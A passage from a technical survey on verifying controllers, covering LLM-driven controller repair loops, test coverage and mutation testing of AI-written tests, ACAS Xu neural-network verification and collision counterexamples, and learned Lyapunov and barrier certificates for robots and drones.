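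One language model writes the controller. If any test fails, a second model reads the failure report and edits the code. If the edited version fails too, the second model adds rules to the prompt, and the first model writes a new controller. Tripathi and colleagues ran this loop five times for each model that wrote controllers, with at most 20 rounds per run.

In one run on the flat map, GPT-5.2's first controller got no closer than about 102 pixels to the goal and used a banned library. The edit made the driving worse. The robot started 222 pixels from the goal and never came closer than about 200. Neither version reached the goal, but neither collided with anything, so both would have passed a suite that tested only for collisions. The second model then added several rules, including one for a manoeuvre to free the robot after 25 steps without progress. The next controller passed after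 one more edit.

All 25 runs on the flat map eventually passed. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 needed at most five rounds, while GPT-4o needed up to 15. Without the loop, Sonnet's first attempt passed in three of five runs, GPT-5.2's in two, and GPT-4o's in none. In Webots, every run passed within nine rounds.

The reported success rates on the flat map look worse, from 14% for GPT-4o to 45% for the two best models, because they include every rejected controller. Each run ends when a controller passes, so five successes took about 11 controllers at the 45% rate and about 35 at the 14% rate.

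The loop is evidently good at getting controllers through this suite, but as with FORGE, the same checks provide both the feedback and the final score. The prompt for the flat map also lists the pass marks. A fair test of the finished controllers would use maps that weren't used in the repairs, and Tripathi and colleagues don't report such a test.

For the e-puck, the "all requirements" claim also depends on information that a physical robot does not have. The prompt instructs the model to read the obstacles' positions from the file that defines the arena, and to steer by the robot's true position, which the simulator supplies. In the five-part form, the claim is that the generated program (A) reaches the goal without collisions and passes the checks on its code (P), in one fixed arena with stationary obstacles (X), given the exact arena layout and robot position (M), as established by test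 runs (T). The paper concludes that the controller can go directly onto the robot, but reports no experiment with a physical robot.

Tripathi and colleagues don't report code coverage. Branch coverage of 100% would also show that every branch ran at least once during the tests, including the one that frees a stuck robot. It would not show that the controller had been tested in a second arena or with an error in the robot's position.

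Other researchers vary the conditions instead. *Generating Automotive Code* (2025) describes tests of AI-written cruise control in which the car ahead behaves randomly, so that the language model cannot fit its code to one scenario. The three resulting programs kept a distance of about 10 m and never braked harder than the permitted 5 m/s². *PLCWorld* (2026) similarly runs AI-written factory controllers in a closed loop with a simulated plant, because each command changes the state of the machines and workpieces and so limits what the program can do next.

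### Planting faults on purpose

Mutation testing measures how well tests detect mistakes in a program. A tool makes small changes to the program, one at a time, and runs the tests on each changed version, called a mutant. If at least one test fails, the mutant is "killed". The mutation score is the share of mutants killed.

The table shows four mutants of the braking code and the commands they produce. The original code gives "drive" at 1.0 m, "brake" at 0.2 m and "drive" at exactly 0.4 m.

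| Change to "brake if distance < 0.4" | At 1.0 m | At 0.2 m | Do the two tests kill it? | At 0.4 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| < becomes > | brake | drive | yes | drive |
| brake command deleted | drive | drive | yes | drive |
| < becomes ≤ | drive | brake | no | brake |
| 0.4 becomes 0.5 | drive | brake | no | brake |

The two tests have full branch coverage but a mutation score of 50%. The surviving mutants show that a test is needed close to the trigger distance. A third test at 0.4 m, with "drive" as the expected command, kills both and raises the score to 100%.

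The robot still crashes. The last mutant is the version with the 0.5 m trigger, which would have stopped in time on a dry floor. Mutation testing treats the original program as correct and every difference from it as a fault, so a test that rejects this fix raises the mutation score.

### What the evidence shows about coverage and bugs

Large test suites usually cover more code and catch more faults than small ones, so coverage and fault detection can rise together even if coverage contributes nothing. In 2014 Inozemtseva and Holmes studied large Java projects and found that the link between coverage and killed mutants largely disappeared when they compared test suites of equal size. Papadakis and colleagues later reported a similar result for mutation scores and real bugs.

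Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate*, repeated both studies with tests written by 11 language models. They used 318 Java methods with known bugs, each in a buggy and a corrected version, and collected 101,123 tests. A test counted as detecting the bug if it passed on the corrected version and failed on the buggy one.

When the models wrote tests from the corrected code, the models whose tests had higher average branch coverage also detected more bugs, with a strong correlation of 0.86. But between test suites written by the same model, the correlation was typically below 0.2. Coverage was therefore nearly useless for judging a particular suite, though it was useful for choosing a model. The 0.86 correlation also rests on only 13 data points, because Zhao and colleagues used one average for each model or mode of a model.

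When the models wrote their tests from the buggy code, the correlation was weak in every comparison. An engineer with a new controller is in this position, since nobody yet knows whether its code is correct.

Zhao and colleagues found that the number of tests made little difference, whereas it mattered in the 2014 study. They attribute this mainly to how the test suites were created. The earlier researchers drew tests at random from a whole project, so larger suites automatically covered more code. In the newer study, language models wrote one suite per method, and longer methods may have needed more tests. The newer result therefore doesn't refute the older one, and neither study concerns robots.

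Al-Ahmad and colleagues found that branch coverage no longer distinguished between recent models. They had ten configurations of models from OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek and Anthropic write tests for 100 Python classes, using four different prompts. Median branch coverage was 100% for every combination of model and prompt. Mutation scores were mostly between 90% and 96%, so the tests usually missed 4 to 10 of every 100 planted faults.

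These figures include only test suites that ran to completion, which about 78% of the suites from GPT-5.2 with reasoning switched on did, but under 17% of those from DeepSeek Reasoner. Scores on a well-known benchmark may also be too high if the model saw the benchmark's code in training. *Benchmarking LLMs for Unit Test Generation from Real-World Functions* (2025) reports that tests by CodeLlama-7B, a small and now old model, reached 62% branch coverage on an established benchmark and 16% on functions chosen to avoid this problem.

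An average can also hide where the gaps are. *Beyond Coverage and Mutation* (2026) scored AI-written tests separately on different kinds of code. The tests did worst on "catch" blocks, which run when an operation fails, scoring 0.10 out of 1. They scored 0.31 on default cases, which handle anything the programmer didn't list. Robot controllers often handle lost sensor signals and invalid readings in these two kinds of code.

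### When the same model writes the code and the tests

One bug that Zhao and colleagues studied was in a method that compares two pieces of text. The method returned "false" when it compared "abc" with the same letters stored in a different type of object, although it should have returned "true". A language model given the corrected method wrote a test requiring "true", but when given the buggy method it wrote a test requiring "false". That test passes on the buggy method, adds to coverage and will fail if somebody fixes the bug.

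The same can happen with the braking robot. A model given the code "brake if distance < 0.4" can easily infer that 0.42 m is safe and write a test that requires the robot to keep driving. Asking for more tests would only entrench the mistake. Mutation testing doesn't help, because it needs a suite that passes on the original program. A correct test that requires braking at 0.42 m fails on that program, so the engineer would have to remove it before starting the analysis.

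A second model that checks the first one's code can still miss errors. In *LLM-Enhanced Symbolic Control for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), one AI agent writes code that describes a control problem, and another compares the code with the original description. The researchers stopped after two rounds of corrections because in longer loops the first agent sometimes produced wrong code that looked valid enough to pass the check.

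Tests that record existing behaviour are a good way to find out whether reorganising code has changed what it does. When AdaCore had an AI agent reorganise its rover's navigation code, the engineer and the agent first built a tool that replays logged sensor data and compares the new commands with the old ones. This comparison doesn't check whether the old commands were correct.

Tests can find errors in the behaviour itself only if their expected results come from somewhere other than the code. Tripathi and colleagues' tests meet this condition, since users define them and "no collisions" doesn't depend on how the controller works. Zhao and colleagues note that language models can sometimes infer what buggy code was meant to do, and that documentation helps them. For the braking robot, it would help to give the model the stopping requirement and the brakes' properties before showing it the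 code.

### Coverage in aviation

Aviation engineers use coverage to check their tests against the requirements. *Comparative Analysis of the Code Generated by Popular Large Language Models* (2025) describes traceability and verification as two of the main concerns of DO-178C, a guidance document for airborne software by the standards bodies RTCA and EUROCAE. Under DO-178C, engineers derive tests from the requirements, run them, and only then measure which parts of the code the tests exercised.

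Any gap in coverage needs an explanation. The engineers may have forgotten a test, the code may do something that no requirement mentions, or it may serve no purpose and should be removed. The required coverage depends on how serious a failure would be. Level C software needs statement coverage, Level B also needs coverage of decision outcomes, and Level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, needs MC/DC as well. *Automated Unit Test Case Generation* (2025), a literature review, reports that MC/DC tests are usually difficult to write by hand when the decisions are complex.

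*Implementation of the Collision Avoidance System for DO-178C Compliance* (2025) describes a drone system that targets Level B. Statement and branch coverage was initially lower than expected in several files, so the team ran more rounds of tests to raise it.

A language model can close such gaps by writing tests from the code. Zhao and colleagues found that code was the model's main input in every evaluation they reviewed. A model working this way can write a test that enters an unexercised branch and records whatever the code does there. Coverage can therefore rise to 100% without anyone asking why the branch exists or whether its behaviour is right.

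### Why the number means even less for a neural network

Suppose a learned controller replaces the braking code. Each of its 100 internal units multiplies its inputs by trained weights, adds the results and outputs zero if the sum is negative. The program that runs the controller is a short loop that applies the same few lines of code to each layer. A single sensor reading runs every line, and it usually gives 100% branch coverage too, because the loop both repeats and ends.

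Setting all the weights to zero would leave the coverage score unchanged, even though the controller would then give the same command at every distance. The weights store what a programmer would write as branches, but coverage tools treat them as data. A network with 100 units that can each be on or off has up to 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) combinations, and a test exercises one.

"DeepXplore" (2017) proposed replacing branch coverage with neuron coverage, the share of a network's units whose output exceeds a chosen threshold for at least one test input. Unlike branch coverage, this measure depends on the network's weights, but it has the same weakness. For example, suppose a network has a single unit that outputs 0.4 minus the distance in metres, or zero if that is negative, and a robot brakes whenever the output is positive. One test at 0.2 m activates the unit and gives 100% neuron coverage, but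 the robot brakes only when the distance falls below 0.4 m, which is too late.

Harel-Canada and colleagues reported in 2020 that increasing neuron coverage in their experiments led to test sets that found fewer defects and whose inputs were less natural.

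## Collision-avoidance networks: proofs about single decisions and about whole flights

Testing a neural network checks one input at a time, but a solver can prove that a property holds for every input in a range. Researchers have tried many such solvers on the same set of networks, an early prototype for ACAS Xu. ACAS Xu advises an uncrewed aircraft (the ownship) to turn when it risks colliding with another aircraft (the intruder).

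*Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (Clavière, Asselin and colleagues, 2020) explains that a group at the standards body RTCA developed ACAS Xu around lookup tables, which hold the best advisory for each situation. The tables take up more than 2 GB, too much for older aircraft computers, so researchers trained neural networks of about 3 MB to imitate them. A collision in a simulation of these prototype networks is therefore no evidence that the table-based system has the same fault.

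Once a second, the prototype takes in seven inputs: the distance to the intruder, its bearing, its heading relative to the ownship's, the speeds of the two aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation (zero if they are already at the same altitude), and the previous advisory. The five possible advisories are "clear of conflict", a weak turn of 1.5° per second to the left or right, and a strong turn of 3° per second to the left or right.

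The system has 45 networks, one for each combination of five possible previous advisories and nine values of the time to loss of vertical separation. The network for the current combination receives the other five inputs and returns a score for each advisory, and the system chooses the advisory with the lowest score. Each network has 300 internal ReLU units, which output zero when their weighted sum is negative.

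### Proving a property for every input in a range

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, illustrate their solver on a tiny network with one input x and two internal units. One unit computes max(0, x), the other max(0, −x), and the output is their sum. Suppose the specification is that for every x between −1 and 1, the output is at most 1. A solver looks for a violation, meaning an x in this range with an output above 1. Each unit can output up to 1, so adding up the separate limits only shows that the output is at most 2. The solver therefore splits the problem in two:

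- If x is zero or more, the second unit outputs zero. The output is then x, which is at most 1.
- If x is zero or less, the first unit outputs zero. The output is then −x, which is also at most 1.

Neither case contains a violation, so the specification holds for all the infinitely many inputs in the range. If the range had been 0 to 1, the solver could have determined from the limits alone that the second unit is always off, and would not have needed to split.

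Once a solver has fixed every unit as on or off, the network reduces to linear equations, and the standard simplex method can determine whether they have a solution. But 300 units give 2³⁰⁰ (about 2 × 10⁹⁰) cases. Reluplex avoids most of them by letting a unit's input and output disagree temporarily and repairing the mismatch later. Only after five repairs to a unit does it split the search into separate on and off cases for that unit. Katz and colleagues often found that after splits on about 10% of the units, the limits on the units' values determined whether each of the others was on or off. On eight simple test queries, Reluplex took at most 93 seconds each, while none of five general-purpose solvers answered more than three within four hours.

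The team then checked ten properties of the prototype. The table shows five of them.

| Property | Requirement | Networks checked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a limit | 45 | holds for 41, no answer for 4 |
| 2 | In the same situation, "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | holds for 1, violated by 35 |
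| 3 | If the intruder is directly ahead and approaching, the advisory is never "clear of conflict" | 42 | holds for all |
| 7 | If vertical separation is large, the advisory is never a strong turn | 1 | no answer |
| 8 | If vertical separation is large and the last advisory was "weak left", the next is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | violated |

The other five properties held for every network checked. For property 8, the solver found an input on which the network's output differed from the lookup table's, and the team planned to retrain the network. Property 2 was stricter than the engineers wanted. Its 35 violations were acceptable because the networks tend to repeat their previous advisory even when the intruder is far away.

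The proofs for property 1 took more than four and a half days of computing, and those for property 3 took about eight hours. Katz and colleagues acknowledge that their solver is not guaranteed to be sound, because it uses rounded arithmetic.

### A turn that comes too late

Property 3 covers only a narrow set of head-on encounters. The intruder must be 1,500 to 1,800 ft away, within about 3.4° of straight ahead, and flying almost directly at the ownship. The ownship must be flying at 980 ft/s or more and the intruder at 960 ft/s or more, so the aircraft meet in less than a second. Even a strong turn moves the ownship only about 20 ft sideways in that time. If both aircraft are at the same altitude, they will pass within 200 ft of each other whatever the network advises.

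A proof for longer distances would still establish only that the network advises some turn, which could be towards the intruder. It would also cover only one decision, and a second later another of the 45 networks could advise the opposite. Whether the aircraft stay apart is a closed-loop property that depends on dozens of successive advisories and on how the aircraft move between them. Katz and colleagues named proving such a property as a possible next step.

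### Tracing collisions back to their start

In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) set out to prove the closed-loop property. Every flight begins with the intruder more than 60,760 ft away, outside the range in which the networks operate. A flight is unsafe if it reaches a near mid-air collision, meaning the aircraft are less than 500 ft apart horizontally with no vertical separation.

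The plant model assumes that the sensors are perfect, the ownship follows each advisory exactly and immediately, both aircraft keep a constant speed, and the intruder flies straight. Bak and Tran acknowledge that a real system would have to cope with much more, but argue that it should at least be safe in these easy conditions. A collision in this model can't be the result of sensor noise or a slow pilot.

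The method adds a rounding step, called quantization, in front of the networks. Initially, it rounded positions to 500 ft, speeds to 100 ft/s and headings to 1.5°. All states that round to the same values lead to the same advisory, so one run of the network gives the advisory for all of them, without a solver like Reluplex. The aircraft in the model still move smoothly, because the rounding affects only the networks' inputs.

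Next, they divided all possible collisions into groups. They fixed the intruder in the middle, flying east, and used 4 squares for the ownship's position, 11 ranges for its speed, 12 for the intruder's speed and 240 for the ownship's heading. Combined with the 5 possible previous advisories and 2 vertical settings (same altitude throughout, or vertical separation running out), these give 1,267,200 groups.

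The program then traces each group back in time. If the last advisory before a collision was "weak right", running the equations of motion backwards for one second gives exactly the states from which such a turn leads to this collision. The ownship would have made that turn only if a network had advised it, so the program runs the five networks that could have been in use and discards every cell in which none of them advises "weak right". It repeats this for each earlier second. If no cells remain, no flight can lead to that group of collisions. If the distance grows beyond 60,760 ft, the program has found a complete flight from a permitted start to a collision.

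That flight might exist only because of the rounding. The program picks a starting point from the last set and replays the flight on the original networks without rounding. If the aircraft collide again, the replayed flight is a counterexample for the original system. If they don't, the program makes the grid finer and starts over.

The attempted proof failed, usually with a collision found in less than a minute on a server with 128 virtual processors. The replays on the original networks also ended in collisions.

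### Turning back into the intruder's path

In one of these flights, the ownship flies at 140 ft/s while the intruder approaches at 1,113 ft/s. The networks advise a turn as soon as the intruder is in range, but less than a minute later the aircraft are 309 ft apart. Bak and Tran suggest that a longer range might fix this.

They found another flight more worrying. The ownship flies at 114 ft/s, and an intruder approaches from behind at 1,100 ft/s, starting 61,462 ft away. The ownship has already crossed the intruder's path and is moving away from it. The starting values in the published trace imply that the intruder would have passed about 4,300 ft away if the ownship had flown straight on. The advisory is "clear of conflict" for the first seven seconds, then changes to "weak right" when the aircraft are 54,540 ft apart. The networks keep advising right turns for 54 seconds, which turns the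 ownship by almost 90° and takes it back into the intruder's path. The flight ends with the aircraft 254 ft apart.

None of the ten properties from 2017 applies at any point in this flight, so proving all of them would not have revealed the problem. It might not show up in the usual measure of collision risk either, which compares the number of near collisions with and without the system over many simulated encounters. A system that causes some collisions can still do well on this measure if it prevents many more.

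A third flight, with an intruder at only 390 ft/s, points to a fault in how the networks receive their inputs. Late in the flight, the intruder's bearing passes directly behind the ownship, where −180° and +180° are the same direction. These two numbers are at opposite ends of the network's input range, and the advisory jumps from "weak left" to "strong right". Bak and Tran consider this the likely cause of the collision.

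### What random simulation finds

Engineers had evaluated the networks in 1.5 million simulated encounters before anyone verified them. To see what a search of that size would find, Bak and Tran simulated 1.5 million random flights under the ideal conditions of their proof attempt, and repeated this 100 times for each vertical setting.

| | Same altitude | Vertical separation running out |
|---|---|---|
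| Average number of unsafe flights per 1.5 million | 17.07 | 0.07 |
| Fastest ownship in an unsafe random flight | 452.3 ft/s | 343.0 ft/s |
| Fastest ownship in a collision found by tracing back | 881.6 ft/s | 964.1 ft/s |

An average of 0.07 per batch means seven unsafe flights in 150 million, so at least 93 of the 100 batches contained none. An engineer who had run a single batch would probably have seen no collision in this setting. With both aircraft at the same altitude, about one flight in 88,000 was unsafe, but all of these flights had a fairly slow ownship, so an engineer might have concluded that fast aircraft were safe.

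Bak and Tran drew speeds and directions evenly from the whole permitted range, so these figures are not accident rates. The original evaluation instead used encounters modelled on real manoeuvres and included sensor noise. It also simulated manoeuvring aircraft, which the backward search leaves out, so the two methods complement each other.

### The speeds for which the proof succeeded

Many of the collisions involved a slow ownship and a fast intruder, so Bak and Tran tried again with the ownship restricted to speeds of 1,000 to 1,200 ft/s, on a grid with cells of 250 ft and 50 ft/s. The program traced about 3.7 million groups of collisions back in about 32 minutes, and none led to a permitted start. The proof covers every intruder speed up to 1,200 ft/s.

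The proof succeeded only for a narrow range of speeds, roughly 680 to 820 mph, at which few uncrewed aircraft ever fly. The range can't extend much lower, because a search of speeds between 950 and 1,000 ft/s found a collision in the original networks with the ownship at 964.1 ft/s (about 657 mph). In that collision, the aircraft end up 498.5 ft apart, only 1.5 ft inside the limit.

Even within this range, the proof covers only the networks with the rounding step in front of them. Bak and Tran point out that the original networks can be unsafe even if the rounded system is safe. An engineer could make the proof apply to the system on the aircraft by installing the rounding step there too, though the advice would be slightly less precise. The system would then behave like a large lookup table, which Bak and Tran think could make it attractive for certification.

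The proof also checks separation only once a second. If two aircraft fly head-on at 1,200 ft/s each, their relative position changes by 2,400 ft between checks. The danger zone is 1,000 ft across, so they could pass through it undetected. Bak and Tran describe how to extend the analysis to all points in time by enlarging the initial set of states, but did not do so. The proof also no longer applies if the intruder turns. No advisory system could guarantee safety against every possible turn, because a faster aircraft can always chase a slower one.

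### Other closed-loop results

In 2020, Clavière and colleagues had already covered the time between advisories, using reachability analysis that runs forward from the start of an encounter. They fixed the speeds at 700 ft/s for the ownship and 600 ft/s for the intruder, put both aircraft at the same altitude, and assumed the sensors detect the intruder at 8,000 ft. They divided the possible starting states into 198,764 boxes and analysed each separately.

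After about 12 days of computing, they had proved the system safe for 90.3% of possible starts. Some of the rest may be safe but unproved because the calculated sets of states were too large, but at least some must lead to real collisions. An intruder that appears exactly head-on at 8,000 ft is about six seconds away, and the first advisory takes effect only after one second. Even if that advisory is a strong turn and the ownship keeps turning, the gap shrinks to about 485 ft.

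The speeds of the two methods are hard to compare because they prove different things. Bak and Tran give a closer comparison with a 2019 analysis of Horizontal CAS, a simplified version of the system with smaller networks. That analysis took 227 processor-hours for a single pair of speeds. For the same speeds, the backward search proved the rounded version of the larger networks safe in 60.6 seconds, or about two processor-hours if it used all 128 virtual processors throughout. The older method could also account for sensor errors and pilot delay.

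The counterexamples rule out any later proof that the original networks are safe over their whole operating range. Researchers still use the networks to test solvers, mostly on properties of single decisions. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) includes the ten properties from 2017 as 186 problems, each with a 116-second limit. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) also uses the networks for a single-decision property, but calculates bounds on the probability of a violation. Closed-loop tools have their own benchmarks. *Closing the Loop* (2026) compares such tools on nine of them, including controllers with 50 to 220 units, which are smaller than any of the 45 networks.

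Closed-loop research has made more progress on a related system, VCAS, whose networks advise climbs and descents instead of turns. *Reachability Analysis Using Hybrid Zonotopes and Functional Decomposition* (2023) calculated which states this system can reach as it switches between nine networks of 100 units each. Three established tools did not support this case.

*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) removed the time limit. It starts from a rule separately proved to keep the system safe indefinitely, such as the braking robot's "drive on only if the distance exceeds v²/2b + εv". A solver then only needs to check that the network never chooses "drive" when the rule forbids it. This is a property of a single decision, as Property 3 was, but Property 3 had no proof that satisfying it would keep the system safe.

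For VCAS, the rule came from an earlier proof about airborne collision avoidance. Some of the networks followed it in level flight, while for others the method returned regions of inputs where they broke it. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026) describes how such regions can help repair a controller. In one cruise-control experiment, NCubeV found the regions where the network broke the safety rule. The researchers gave these regions to a second program, along with a safe command for each, such as full braking, to patch the network there.

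## Learned controllers with a proof of stability or safety for a region of states

The proof for VCAS relied on an existing safety rule. Many robots have no such rule, so researchers train a second function, called a certificate, alongside the controller. The certificate assigns a number to every state of the robot. If that number changes in the right way at every step, the robot stays safe or returns to its target, however long it runs.

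### Lyapunov and barrier functions

A Lyapunov function V resembles the energy of a ball rolling in a bowl, which friction reduces until the ball rests at the bottom. Writing x for the current state and x' for the next one, it must meet three conditions:

- V is zero at the target.
- V is positive everywhere else.
- V falls at every step, so V(x') < V(x).

The third condition usually holds only near the target. If it holds wherever V(x) is below some limit c, a run that starts below c stays below c and approaches the target. The region of attraction is the set of all starting states from which the robot returns to the target, and a Lyapunov function usually proves convergence from only part of it. In *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data*, a 2026 study of a magnetically levitated iron ball, the controller's region of attraction was larger than the proof guaranteed.

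A barrier function B shows that the robot never enters an unsafe state. B must be zero or negative at every permitted starting state and positive in every unsafe state. Whenever B(x) ≤ 0, B(x') ≤ 0 must also hold, where x' is the state that follows x. The braking robot's invariant shows the same for that robot.

### A controller with a limited push

Let x be a robot's deviation from its target. Left alone, the deviation grows by 20% per step. The controller pushes back in proportion to the deviation, but its motor can push by at most 0.5:

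x' = 1.2x + u, with u = −0.7x, limited to 0.5 in size.

Up to |x| = 0.5/0.7 ≈ 0.71, the limit has no effect, and each step halves the deviation. Above that, a positive x becomes 1.2x − 0.5, which is smaller than x as long as 0.2x < 0.5, or x < 2.5. The same holds for negative x with the signs reversed. V(x) = |x| is therefore a Lyapunov function for all states with |x| below 2.5. Starting from 2.0, x goes to 1.9, 1.78 and 1.64, reaches about 0.71 after seven steps, and then halves at every step. No other controller could enlarge the region, because none can apply an input larger than 0.5.

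If the robot starts at a deviation of exactly 2.5, the push cancels the growth and the deviation stays at 2.5 forever. The barrier function B(x) = |x| − 2.5 still works for this start because the deviation never exceeds 2.5, even though it never returns to zero.

If the true growth factor is 1.3, about 8% above the value in the plant model, the region shrinks by a third, to |x| < 0.5/0.3 ≈ 1.67. A run from 2.0, well inside the proved region, then goes to 2.1, 2.23, 2.40 and 2.62, and keeps growing.

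An engineer can allow for this by requiring a margin, such as V falling by at least 10% per step. The margin makes the proved region smaller, since for the original plant 1.2x − 0.5 ≤ 0.9x holds only up to x ≈ 1.67. Raising the factor to 1.3 adds 0.1x to the next state, which the margin covers, so every start below 1.67 still returns.

### Training the certificate and the controller together

In *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024) trained neural controllers together with their Lyapunov functions. They built each function V to be zero at the target and positive everywhere else. For example, V can be the absolute difference between a network's output at x and its output at the target, plus a term that grows with the distance from the target. Only the third condition then has to be learned and proved. They state it with a margin: V(x')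 − V(x) ≤ −κV(x), where κ is a small positive constant.

The training repeats three steps:

1. The program picks random states in a box around the target and moves each one in the direction in which it violates the condition more strongly.
2. It adds the violating states it finds to the training data.
3. It adjusts the weights of the controller and the certificate to reduce the violations.

Once the search finds no more violations, a verifier checks the entire region. Researchers call this procedure counterexample-guided training. In the small example, if the claimed region were |x| < 3, the search would soon find x = 2.8, which moves to 2.86. No change to the controller can fix this, so training has to shrink the region.

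It can also shrink the region too far. If V is above the limit c at almost every state, the proof covers almost no states. Shi, Li and colleagues (2024) warn of this in *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* and add a training term that penalises small regions. Anyone who reports such a proof should therefore report the size of the region.

Some earlier methods ran a compute-intensive verifier in every training round to find counterexamples. Yang and colleagues replaced it with the search described above, which takes less compute, and ran the verifier only at the end. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (Ledesma Martin and Pauli, 2026) combines the two approaches. It uses the search during training and, if verification fails, feeds any violations found back into training. On a pendulum, its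 best neural certificate passed verification at the first attempt in all five runs, while the one that needed the most attempts took more than nine on average.

### How a verifier covers a whole region

Yang and colleagues used the verifier α,β-CROWN, which calculates a bound on the worst violation anywhere in a box of states. If the bound rules out a violation, the box is verified. Otherwise, the verifier splits the box and repeats the calculation on each part.

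The small example shows why splitting helps. For x between 1 and 2, the next state lies between 0.7 and 1.9. Comparing only these ranges can't rule out a step from 1 to 1.9, so it doesn't prove that V falls. For x between 1.95 and 2, the next state is at most 1.9, which is below every state in the box, so V falls throughout. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) notes that such interval bounds often become useless on large domains. α,β-CROWN uses tighter bounds that track how the output depends on the input.

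Boxes that touch the target are still difficult to check. For x between 0 and 0.1, the next state can be as large as 0.05 while the current one can be 0. Shrinking the box doesn't remove the problem. Ledesma Martin and Pauli therefore exclude a small neighbourhood of the target from the check, and they acknowledge that their result doesn't prove convergence to the target itself.

Yang and colleagues found a programming mistake in how Wu and colleagues had applied this exclusion to a controller for a simplified aircraft with six state variables, which they had reported as verified in 2023. Wu and colleagues meant to skip only states in which all six variables were smaller than 0.1 in size, about a millionth of the box. Their code skipped every state in which *any* of the six was smaller than 0.1, which is 47% of the box. After the correction, training no longer produced a verifiable controller.

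The certified region also depends on which condition the verifier checks. Earlier methods required V to fall everywhere in a box and then kept only the largest set of the form V(x) < c that fits inside. In a two-dimensional example from Yang and colleagues, every state in a square moves 10% closer to the centre at each step, so the whole square is safe, but the older method certifies only the circle inside it, which covers 79% of the area. Yang and colleagues instead use the verifier to check that each state in the box either lies outside the claimed region or moves to a state that has a lower V and is still in the box.

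In the tutorial *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), the user supplies the plant, the controller and the certificate as three program modules, so the verifier would not detect a wrong growth factor in the plant.

### From pendulums to a drone with eight dimensions

Yang and colleagues verified controllers for a pendulum, a vehicle following a path, and a drone that moves only in a vertical plane. The drone's state has six dimensions: two for position, one for tilt, and three for their rates of change. Its controller has just two layers of eight units each.

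In a harder version, the controller isn't given the drone's state. A second small network estimates it from a simulated lidar, which measures the distance to the ground along six rays. The proof has to cover four state variables and the error in each estimate, which makes eight dimensions. It assumes flat ground and noise-free readings, and the verified region lies within 0.1 m of the target height. Yang and colleagues describe the result as the first formal neural certificate for a drone of this kind.

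In a 2026 conference paper, Shi and colleagues kept the networks equally small but changed the training. They trained on boxes that cover the whole search area instead of on individual bad states. For each box, the program calculates the same kind of bound that the verifier will use later, and training pushes this bound down. The program splits boxes that still fail. For the six-dimensional drone, the number of boxes grew from 46,336 to about 29 million, of which 95.6% passed without further splitting. The verifier started from these boxes and split the remaining 4.4% until all of them passed.

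The table compares the two studies. The regions are shares of the box that Shi and colleagues searched, calculated from the volumes they report.

| System | Dimensions | Yang and colleagues: region, time | Shi and colleagues: region, time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, strong motor | 2 | 41%, 33 s | 88%, 1.8 s |
| Drone in a plane, state known | 6 | 0.06%, 1.1 h | 1.0%, 49 s |
| Drone in a plane, lidar | 8 | 0.0007%, 8.9 h | 0.1%, 0.8 h |

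The times cover verification only. Training took Shi and colleagues another 1.5 hours for the drone with a known state and two hours for the one with lidar. Without the boxes from training, the verifier did not finish checking the lidar drone within 12 hours.

Comparing regions by volume exaggerates differences in width when there are many dimensions. Shi and colleagues' region for the lidar drone is 164 times larger by volume, but making a region 1.9 times wider in each of eight dimensions is enough to produce about that ratio. A region that fills 1% of a six-dimensional box can span 46% of the box's width in every dimension. An engineer needs to know these widths in metres and degrees, because they determine how hard a gust of wind can push the drone before the guarantee no longer holds.

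A more expressive certificate doesn't always prove a larger region. Ledesma Martin and Pauli compared five neural certificate designs, each with about 320 to 340 parameters, with a quadratic formula. All the controllers had 177 parameters. For the pendulum, the proven region was on average more than twice as large with the best neural design as with the quadratic formula. For the path-following vehicle, the quadratic formula gave the larger region once the program had extended the check beyond the training area, averaging 56 against 24 for the best network. The pendulum was an easy case, since its motor can produce eight times the torque needed to hold it horizontally.

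The main results in all three studies come from mathematical models, not physical robots. Ledesma Martin and Pauli's model also simplifies time by holding speeds and accelerations constant for 0.05 seconds before they jump to new values.

### Proofs, searches and samples

*Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) reports regions up to 150,000 times larger than those of earlier methods. The largest increase is for the six-dimensional drone, and is equivalent to a region about seven times wider in each direction. Li and colleagues ran a strong search for violations and found none, but they didn't prove that the drone converges from this region. Shi and colleagues did prove convergence from their smaller region for the same type of drone.

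Li and colleagues report three levels of evidence. They proved convergence for systems with two and four dimensions. For six dimensions, they relied on the search for states that violate the certificate's condition. For a drone in three-dimensional space, a system with 12 dimensions, they simulated more than a million runs from random starts, and all of them converged. But longer searches often found states that violated the condition, so the certificate, as it stands, proves nothing about the whole region. The drone may still converge from those states, because V can rise briefly during a run that later converges.

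Their comparison of training methods shows how much a sampled test can miss. Without the counterexample stage, every controller trained for the six-dimensional drone and for a cart balancing a pole passed the sampled test, but none passed the search for violations.

For the six-dimensional drone, they also proved the weaker property that it never leaves a set of states once inside. They checked only a thin shell around the set and showed that V falls everywhere in the shell, so no run can cross it from inside. This barrier argument took about 58 hours of computing and does not show that the drone ever reaches its target.

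Accurate wording for these results would be:

| System | Evidence | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| Cart with pole, 4 dimensions | Proof | In the model, every run from the region enters a small set around the target and stays there |
| Drone in a plane, 6 dimensions | Proof of the barrier property, search for the rest | In the model, no run leaves the set V ≤ 0.2; a search found no violation of the convergence condition in the claimed region |
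| Drone in 3D, 12 dimensions | Simulated runs | More than a million simulated runs from random starts all converged; the certificate's condition fails at some states |

The term "certified" could mislead readers about the second system and would be wrong for the third. "Learned with a Lyapunov function" is accurate for all three but leaves out whether anyone checked the function.

### What a statistical guarantee adds

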